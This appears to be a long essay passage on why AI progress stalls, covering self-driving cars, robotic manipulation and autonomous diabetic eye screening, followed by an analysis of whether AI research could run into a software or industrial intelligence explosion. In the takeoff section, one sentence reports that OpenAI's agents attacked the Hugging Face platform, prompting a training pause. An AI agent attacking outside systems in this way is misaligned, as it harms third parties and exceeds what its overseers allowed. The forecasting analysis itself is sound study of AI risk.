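Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes to store, 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a finished set of movement skills through genes. It must have improved the brain's structure and the way the brain learns, which would explain how a child can learn to use its hands from so little experience.

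This also affects how people judge difficulty. Strong selection leaves little variation in a skill, so nearly everyone can pick up a cup, while mathematical ability varies enormously. People consider mathematics harder because the best are so far ahead of the average. Erdil concludes that, given equal training time, AI should tend to automate a task earlier if human skill at it varies widely.

In December 2024 he expected AI to automate mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. Progress since then fits that order. But mathematics and software also have automatic checks and large written records, so their rapid progress could be due to data instead of evolution.

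*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects the paradox as a general rule because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving out both groups makes it look as if all tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI.

The essay also disputes that reasoning is easy for computers. Early programs reasoned well only in closed domains with fixed rules, and open-ended problems turned out to require common sense, which people find easy. The essay also warns against assuming that robotics will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved suddenly with deep learning around 2012.

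The criticism of the sample is convincing against a universal law, but it gives less reason to dismiss the long delay in robot hands, which is real however many other tasks researchers ignored. Moravec's argument fits manipulation well, but it fits reading scans less well because that is a recent skill that people take years to learn.

### Why Tesla's larger data supply did not put it ahead

Waymo's lead over Tesla shows that the amount of data does not by itself determine progress. By early 2020, Tesla's customers had driven about 3 billion miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, according to the company. Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo opened its driverless service that October, while Tesla began removing employees from its robotaxis only in January 2026.

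Most of the miles Tesla's cars drive add little useful training data, because most driving is uneventful and the cars send back only a small selection of what they record. Until 2024, Tesla also relied largely on hand-written code for planning, so its software could not learn to plan simply by copying recordings of good drivers.

The two companies also took on different tasks. Tesla wanted a system that would work almost everywhere with cameras and no detailed stored maps, while Waymo started in one part of the Phoenix area with lidar and detailed maps. Lidar measures distances that Tesla's software has to estimate from images, and a small service area leaves out many rare situations.

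Waymo may even have had more data than Tesla on the roads it needed to drive. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019. If the test area contained 2,000 miles of road, an illustrative figure, they passed each point about 3,000 times that year on average. Tesla's 3 billion miles, spread evenly over the roughly 4 million miles of US roads, would come to about 750 passes.

Goldberg points to engineering, and says he has been told that Waymo succeeded by combining learned models with older methods, which engineers can test and repair one part at a time. Waymo's remote staff also help when a car's software has low confidence in what to do. Such a system can be good enough to put into service before it has much data, and daily use then produces more. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, and Ambi's sorting robots work the same way.

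Tesla and Waymo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which of these advantages mattered most. It does rule out the simplest data explanation, that the company with the most recorded miles wins. If Tesla eventually matches Waymo's safety record with cameras alone, that would be evidence that enough data can replace lidar and detailed maps, though doing so would have taken several more years.

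## Telling a capability stall from a deployment stall

Better data and simulators can end a capability stall, but they do little to end a deployment stall, in which the system already works. From 2018, US clinics could buy software that screened patients for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, but five years later they hardly used it.

### Four questions to ask

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
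| Does any system match skilled people on the full range of cases? | The remaining obstacles are mostly to deployment | It is a capability stall |
| Does its performance hold without human help? | The system has the whole skill | People still supply part of the skill |
| Do people use it where the law already allows it? | It is good and cheap enough for some buyers | The law is not the only obstacle |
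| Does use jump when a rule, price or payment changes? | The old rule or price was holding it back | Another obstacle remains, or the change was too small |

Any of these answers can mislead. Researchers may drop blurred images from a test, and a company may show its robot only with the objects it handles best. Some tests, such as Radiology's Last Exam, are too hard to represent everyday work.

Human help to AI systems is easy to overlook. Remote staff advise Waymo's cars, for example, and a person may break a recipe into steps for a robot. But skilled people get help too, as when a radiologist asks a colleague about a puzzling scan, so a fair test removes only the help that a skilled person would not need.

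Low use of a system that the law allows is hard to interpret, because buyers may know of faults that the trials missed, or the system may work well but cost too much. High use can also be misleading if the seller is losing money on every sale or if people check all the output.

A jump in use after a rule changes is good evidence that the rule was an obstacle. If use stays flat, the system may still be good but held back by another obstacle.

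### The trial of autonomous eye screening

More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. Screening at an ordinary clinic could reach people who never visit an eye specialist.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the result, according to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018). Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018).

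*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. At least one of the researchers worked for IDx, which made the system. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. To establish who had the disease, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them.

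The team could fully analyse the results of 819 people:

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

About 73% of the patients the software referred had the disease, compared with 4% of those it did not refer. The team had recruited extra high-risk patients, and after adjusting for this it reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that it had discussed with the FDA.

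The group of 819 excluded 40 people who lacked a complete grading from the specialist centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The group also excluded 33 people whose photographs the software rejected as too poor to judge, ten of whom had the disease. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images, so sensitivity fell by about ten percentage points with the move to real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter grading and partly to photographs taken by less experienced staff.

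In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, depending on the study. IDx-DR caught a larger share than any of these groups. It also caught a larger share than the 14 ophthalmologists in Johnson's benchmark, but raised more false alarms than they did. These comparisons are rough because none of the doctors examined the same patients as IDx-DR.

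The software also screens only for retinopathy, while an ophthalmologist would normally look for glaucoma as well. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. IDx-DR could therefore plausibly match skilled people at screening for retinopathy, but not at a whole eye exam.

For that one question, staff had to take the photographs, and about a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils, but nobody had to judge the images.

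Larger studies of other systems also suggest that AI can do this job. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports a pooled analysis of 17 studies and 162,695 exams, in which the EyeArt system had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. In Britain, researchers tested algorithms on images from more than 200,000 National Health Service screening visits. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*, which relies on a statement by the Indian company Remidio, reports that Remidio's system caught 87% of cases that needed referral and about 97% of the most advanced ones. Only 8 of the 32 algorithms first considered reached the final analysis, so the results may not represent a typical product, but one good system is enough to end a capability stall.

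### Payment and use since 2021

From January 2021, US clinics could bill for autonomous eye screening under its own payment code. Medicare's regional contractors set the first prices. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*, several paid $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less, which could slow patients' access there. Later that year, Medicare set a national rate of $45.36. Private insurers negotiated a median rate of $127.81, according to Norman's *As AI eye exams prove their worth, lessons for future tech emerge*.

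The difference matters because clinics generally pay the software company a subscription or licence fee. If that fee and the camera cost a clinic $10,000 a year, the clinic would need about 220 exams to cover the cost at Medicare's rate, but only 78 at the private rate.

Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 62 US healthcare organisations used the code 58 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. Of 154,136 cases of eye imaging since 2021, only 3,440 involved AI. The study was not a sample of the whole population, and more than 80% of the patients who had AI screening lived in the South, which suggests that a few organisations accounted for most of the screening.

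Over the same period, use of ordinary remote imaging, in which a clinic photographs the eye and a person elsewhere reads the image, rose by 185%. Remote imaging also needs a camera and staff time, so those can't be the only reasons AI screening failed to grow. The researchers also list cost, lack of awareness, difficulty fitting the software into existing systems, and the need for FDA approval with each type of camera.

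Liability is probably not the main reason either. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the maker of IDx-DR accepts legal responsibility by contract, so the clinician does not have to.

The software was also useful to the clinics that adopted it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the software improved both screening and follow-up. AI exams during ordinary visits raised the screening rate in clinics for young people from 49% to 95%, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*.

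The share of patients who get examined can matter more than the accuracy of the exam. If eye doctors find 73% of cases but only 49% of patients see one, they catch about 36% of all cases. If software finds 87% of cases and 95% of patients have the exam, it catches about 83%. These rates come from different groups of patients, so the calculation is only an illustration.

Autonomous eye screening was therefore in a deployment stall from 2018 to at least 2023. The payment code did not end the stall, though a higher payment rate might have.

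Later reports are more optimistic. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI in Ophthalmology* calls this one of the most successful uses of AI in US healthcare and gives much of the credit to the payment code. The maker of IDx-DR reports more than 1,000 clinics, and AEYE Health (2026), which sells a rival system, claims dozens of hospitals and health systems and rapidly accelerating adoption. These are the companies' own figures, and they do not show how many patients each site screens. In October 2026 an eye specialist still described many AI tools as expensive and hard to implement, and said understaffed clinics often lack time to take the images (Steinzor and Armstrong (2026), in *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*).

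### Driving, manipulation, radiology and ARC

The same questions give different answers for different parts of one job, so the table divides some of the cases:

| Task and period | Did any system match skilled people? | What happened where the law allowed it? | Type of stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 1995 to 2020 | No | Developers kept a person at the wheel for most trips | Capability |
| City driving in Waymo's areas, 2020 to 2026 | Yes, with some remote help | Use grew to over half a million rides a week | Capability stall over |
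| Freeway driving, 2025 to 2026 | No, cars kept entering roadworks | Waymo opened the service, then withdrew it | Capability |
| Repetitive handling at a fixed workstation, 2026 | Possibly, on company figures | Too early to tell | Unclear |
| Handling unfamiliar objects, 2015 to 2026 | No | People still do the work | Capability |
| Reading mammograms, 2021 to 2026 | Possibly, but the main trial kept a radiologist on every case | Swedish clinics in the trial used AI to support radiologists | Partly deployment |
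| Reading all kinds of scan, 2016 to 2026 | No | Hospitals use AI for narrow tasks | Capability |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to December 2024 | No | Nobody needed permission | Capability |

Driving before 2020 seems to have been a capability stall rather than a deployment stall caused by regulators. Arizona allowed driverless rides, but in early 2020 Waymo still put an operator in the car for at least 90% of its rides around Phoenix.

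A stall can be one of capability even when a ban blocks deployment. California barred Waymo from its freeways because the cars had failed there, and lifting the ban would not make them better at recognising cones. Radiology is harder to classify because US payment rules require a physician's final reading, so nobody can observe whether hospitals would let AI read normal mammograms alone if they could bill for it.

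### How one kind of stall leads to the other

Regulators and buyers often hold up deployment until they see proof that a system is reliable. Much of that proof comes only from wide use, as do many of the examples developers need to improve the system, so a deployment stall can prolong a capability stall. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, uses self-driving cars as an example of this feedback between adoption and innovation.

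The eye-screening trial shows how little a small test can prove. The software caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but a system that missed 17% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all 16. A cautious clinic might want better evidence before relying on the software, but if every clinic waits, that evidence will have to come from something other than routine clinical use.

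Researchers can test medical-image algorithms on archived images. British researchers, for example, could use images from 200,000 visits without letting any algorithm decide a patient's care. Recorded drives are less useful for testing a driverless car, because the car's own actions change what happens next.

A medical AI system does not automatically improve with use. IDx had to lock its software before the trial so that the results would apply to a single version. Data from clinics could improve only a later version, which might need its own approval.

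### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the case for slow adoption in an essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish four stages:

- Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as large language models.
- Innovation: companies turn it into products.
- Adoption: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: use spreads through society, which may require new laws, social norms and ways of organising firms.

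Each stage has its own speed limits, and they argue that more capable AI will not remove those on diffusion. People take time to learn new tools, and institutions can take far longer to change. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

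Eye screening fits this argument well. A capable product failed to spread within five years, even with FDA authorisation, a payment code and a maker that accepted liability.

One of their examples shows that a deployment stall can also end suddenly. They write that hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after their release. GPT-5 then chose automatically when to use reasoning, and use rose dramatically. The product change removed an obstacle without requiring millions of people to change their habits.

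The opposing view is that general-purpose AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States used generative AI by May 2026.

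But only about a quarter of those users, or roughly 15% of the population, used it every day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their earlier figures showing that 40% of US adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business and 22% expected to within six months. The firms using AI tended to be large, accounting for 32% of employment, and most used it in three or fewer business functions. In the Stanford lab's survey of executives in seven countries, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

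Rapid growth in chatbot use is weak evidence that driverless cars or autonomous diagnosis will spread as quickly. People can try a chatbot without special equipment or a regulator's permission, and they can ignore a bad answer. A clinic that uses autonomous screening has to buy a camera, change its routine, and send patients home without a doctor checking the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons may understate one advantage of chatbots. Once people and firms use a general-purpose system, its developer can upgrade it for all of them at once. A new ability may then spread without another purchase, at least for work that needs no further approval or reorganisation.

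*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that AI could have gradual effects at first and still differ fundamentally from earlier technologies. Slow adoption would then give people more time to adjust, but it would not show that AI's eventual effects will resemble those of electricity or computers.

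## What the stalls imply for an intelligence explosion

The long stalls in driving and robotics are only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because AI research doesn't require self-driving cars or robot hands. They would matter much more if AI had also stalled at a skill that AI research depends on. In 2026, the most likely such skill is research judgement, which includes choosing what to study and recognising when an approach has failed.

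An intelligence explosion could take two forms. In a software explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms and data so quickly that progress accelerates even without extra chips. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories and more robots, so physical production accelerates too.

### The case that stalls count against a fast takeoff

The argument for gradual progress has two premises:

1. Demonstrations of driving and other skills led people to expect full automation many years too early.
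2. AI research has a long tail of unusual problems too, and demonstrations leave most of them out.
3. Therefore, AI will take over research gradually, without an explosion.

Andrej Karpathy, who described the march of nines, holds a version of this view. He expects agents that can work like employees to take about a decade to build, and told Patel that artificial general intelligence would blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. He thinks AI needs to improve in many areas at once. He sees AI as a continuation of code editors and search engines, which have helped programmers write better software for decades.

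Karpathy had encountered the long tail in his own programming. While he was writing nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT with about 8,000 lines of code, AI models kept trying to insert a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. The models were good at code that many people had written before but poor at unusual code.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz replies that AI was already speeding up AI research, so the next ten years are unlikely to resemble the last ten. He also thinks developers can often work around one weakness by spending more on everything else.

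Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change mainly because new technology spreads slowly. US clinics, for example, hardly increased their use of autonomous eye screening in two years. The argument is weaker inside AI companies, which build the tools, use them first and need nobody's approval. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

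AI companies can still decide to slow down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But restricting some models may do little to slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

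### The case that stalls are beside the point

Others argue that AI research lacks the features that made driving and manipulation so slow:

1. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers.
2. A failed attempt usually costs only computing time, and software can often check the result.
3. Better algorithms can make AI more capable on the same chips.
4. Therefore, a software explosion could begin while robots are still clumsy.

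Eth and Davidson defend this conclusion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that past research has improved algorithms quickly enough for the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns, where each improvement is harder to find than the last.

AI can be much less reliable and still be useful when failed attempts do little harm and it can try again. Suppose only 1% of the changes an AI proposes to a program are improvements. If it tries 300, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A driverless car needs to be far more reliable because it cannot attempt a junction 300 times and keep the best result.

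One of Anthropic's tests fits this description. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. The average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. A researcher with several weeks would presumably get further.

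Trial and error works less well when checks are expensive or unreliable. If each of the 300 changes needed a $1 million training run, the search would cost $300 million. If the check wrongly passed 5% of the bad changes, about 15 would get through along with the three good ones, and someone would still have to tell them apart. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on how much of AI research can be checked cheaply and accurately.

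### If the slowest task sets the pace

A third position accepts that AI will speed up much of the research but denies that this is enough for an explosion:

1. Research combines many kinds of work, and AI cannot yet speed up all of them.
2. The slow work takes up more of the total time as the rest gets faster.
3. Therefore, the slow work limits the pace of the whole.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

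1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous, *p*/*s* falls to zero and the project runs 1/0.1 = 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is 10 times as fast | Whole project if that share is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
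| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

Anthropic has already met this problem. Human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, people still set the direction of research, but 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or more. By Amdahl's law, at most 1% of the original work could then be left to people.

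Even with a speedup limit of ten times, a decade of progress could take one year. Amdahl's law can therefore rule out a runaway explosion but still allow a dangerously fast one. METR (2026) made a similar point when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### How far one kind of work can replace another

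Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but a researcher with very fast coding help might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero for inputs like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and high for inputs like butter and margarine.

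Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied the idea to coding. Suppose coding originally takes up a share *β* of a researcher's time, AI makes it *g* times as fast, and the researcher then divides their time in the best possible way. Their total output rises by a factor of

*U* = [*β* *g*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>

When *σ* is zero, this is Amdahl's law. If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous, the overall speedup is at most 10 times at *σ* = 0 and 100 times at *σ* = 0.5. There is no limit once *σ* reaches 1. A modest difference in *σ* therefore determines whether the slowest task is a serious obstacle.

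Kwa estimated *σ* from Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. If coding had taken half their time and *σ* were zero, their code output could at most have doubled. If *σ* were 0.3, AI would have to have made coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers that implausible and puts *σ* at 0.5 or more.

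Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His calculation also depends on the extra code being as useful as the old, but AI often writes longer code for the same function, and people now build tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure based on an earlier METR trial, his estimate falls to around 2. Anthropic also thinks the eightfold increase overstates the true gain.

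### Whether experiments are the limit

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and better AI researchers do not automatically have more chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is the increase in researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the increase in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive, as Kwa's simplest model predicts, and computing power stays the same, AI progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast.

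The formula gives computing power a large role but sets no upper limit on what better researchers can achieve. If experiments and research labour are instead needed in nearly fixed proportions, progress would soon depend almost entirely on the supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, with most of the rest going on experiments. It also cites a study by Whitfill and Wu that tried to measure how far labour could replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

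Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles, the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and conclude that there may be ways around both. For example, more efficient algorithms let each experiment run on less computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Some new ideas may therefore be of little use until developers have more chips to run them on.

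AI companies could help settle the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They admit this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper alternative in which companies ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

### Research judgement as a possible stalled skill

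People still do most of the high-level planning at AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

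*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. It took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

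Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original researchers' ideas. But they gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but they added caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

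The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The graders also helped write the study, and its core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days, so the study does not show how much better a person would have done in that time. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. But the failures were severe enough that mild grading bias is unlikely to explain them.

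An Anthropic experiment had a very different result. Its agents studied whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the stronger model's ability the supervision recovered. Two researchers recovered 23% in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Together, the two studies suggest that agents can do excellent research when given a good metric to improve, but struggle when they have to decide what counts as success.

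Anthropic also has evidence that judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, the researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing a research problem.

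AI does some parts of AI research convincingly and still does others badly. It is too early to call this weakness a stall, because agents have only recently become able to attempt whole projects.

### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

An explosion might not follow even if AI could do all the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people could design better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But improvements may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose the first doubling in the efficiency of AI algorithms takes a year. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, there will be an explosion within five years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, progress will slow down.

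Cunningham and colleagues state the condition as a product of three numbers:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms improve. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimate for *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the estimate for *c* is about 6.5. So *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

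The estimate of the actual gain uses a poll in which the median Anthropic researcher reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Claude's score on the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, so the gain per point was (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. Kwa's lower estimate of 2.5 times would give about 6%. Both are below the threshold, and the poll probably overstates the gain. METR considered a similar survey of Anthropic staff weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

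But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold increase had come during the last eight points, the gain would have been about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The pace of that acceleration would also depend on how long a better model takes to make research more productive, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out.

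A feedback loop strong enough to start an intelligence explosion may not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on whatever AI cannot improve. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so mathematics and software might advance quickly while fields with results that are harder to check hardly change.

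### What a stall predicts about its own end

The length of a stall is a poor guide to how much longer it will last. The stall on ARC's first version ended abruptly after five years, while driverless rides became available to the public 25 years after a computer steered a minivan most of the way across the United States.

It is more useful to ask whether the remaining failures share a cause. On ARC, many different failures occurred because systems couldn't adapt during the test, so scores jumped once a method allowed them to. Driving systems failed in many unrelated situations, and no single method has fixed all of those failures.

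The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found look more like ARC's. Both agents dropped promising ideas too early and did not start again when they should have. A better training method might correct both failures across many projects. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the score for such training, since the agents' own reviewer rejected their poor drafts. But that reviewer was never given a good paper, so it might reject everything.

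Choosing research problems may be more like driving. It can take years to discover whether a research direction was worthwhile, and what a model learns about choosing well in one field may help it little in another. Training on such slow and varied feedback could take a long time.

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Its examples are all skills that AI has already learned, which makes the pattern look more reliable than it is. AI has still not mastered robotic manipulation after decades of work. Anthropic acknowledges that great research judgement may need a new idea rather than more data and computing power, but thinks AI would keep accelerating research even if it never acquired good taste.

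Past stalls are therefore a reason for wide uncertainty about dates, and forecasts vary widely. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress, by one broad measure, would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is a different event and could happen without an intelligence explosion.

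### Robots and an industrial explosion

Stalls in the physical world are a more direct obstacle to an industrial explosion:

1. Production can grow explosively only if machines do nearly all the physical work of making more machines.
2. Robots cannot yet handle unfamiliar objects and situations reliably.
3. Therefore, an industrial explosion has to wait until the manipulation stall ends.

Amdahl's reasoning applies to workers too. If people still had to do 10% of the work of building each factory, the same workforce could build at most ten times as many factories. Growth beyond that would require more people or better robots.

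The second premise may overstate how capable robots need to be. Engineers can divide a factory's work into the repetitive jobs that robots already do best, so the factory does not need a robot versatile enough to tidy any kitchen. People would still have to handle breakdowns and unusual repairs, but these might be a small share of the work.

Automated researchers might also shorten the manipulation stall by designing better touch sensors, more accurate simulators and learning methods that need fewer demonstrations. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress could take about a decade. They expect this even without a software feedback loop or any further growth in computing power.

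How much time this would save depends on how much of the delay comes from research rather than physical work. Suppose ending the stall would take people 20 more years, with 12 spent on design and analysis and 8 on building and testing hardware. Instantaneous research would still leave the 8 years. More machines could shorten some of the testing, since 1,000 robots can record a year of experience in about nine hours. But a month of testing can't show how a robot's joints will wear over five years, however many robots are used.

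Faster testing can also mean taking more risk. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive RAND's minimum of 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but a regulator would have to let all 10,000 onto public roads before anyone knew how often they would kill people.

Physical delays could also slow a software explosion if AI research turns out to need many more chips, because developers would have to wait for chip factories, power stations and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, an obstacle that better algorithms cannot directly remove.
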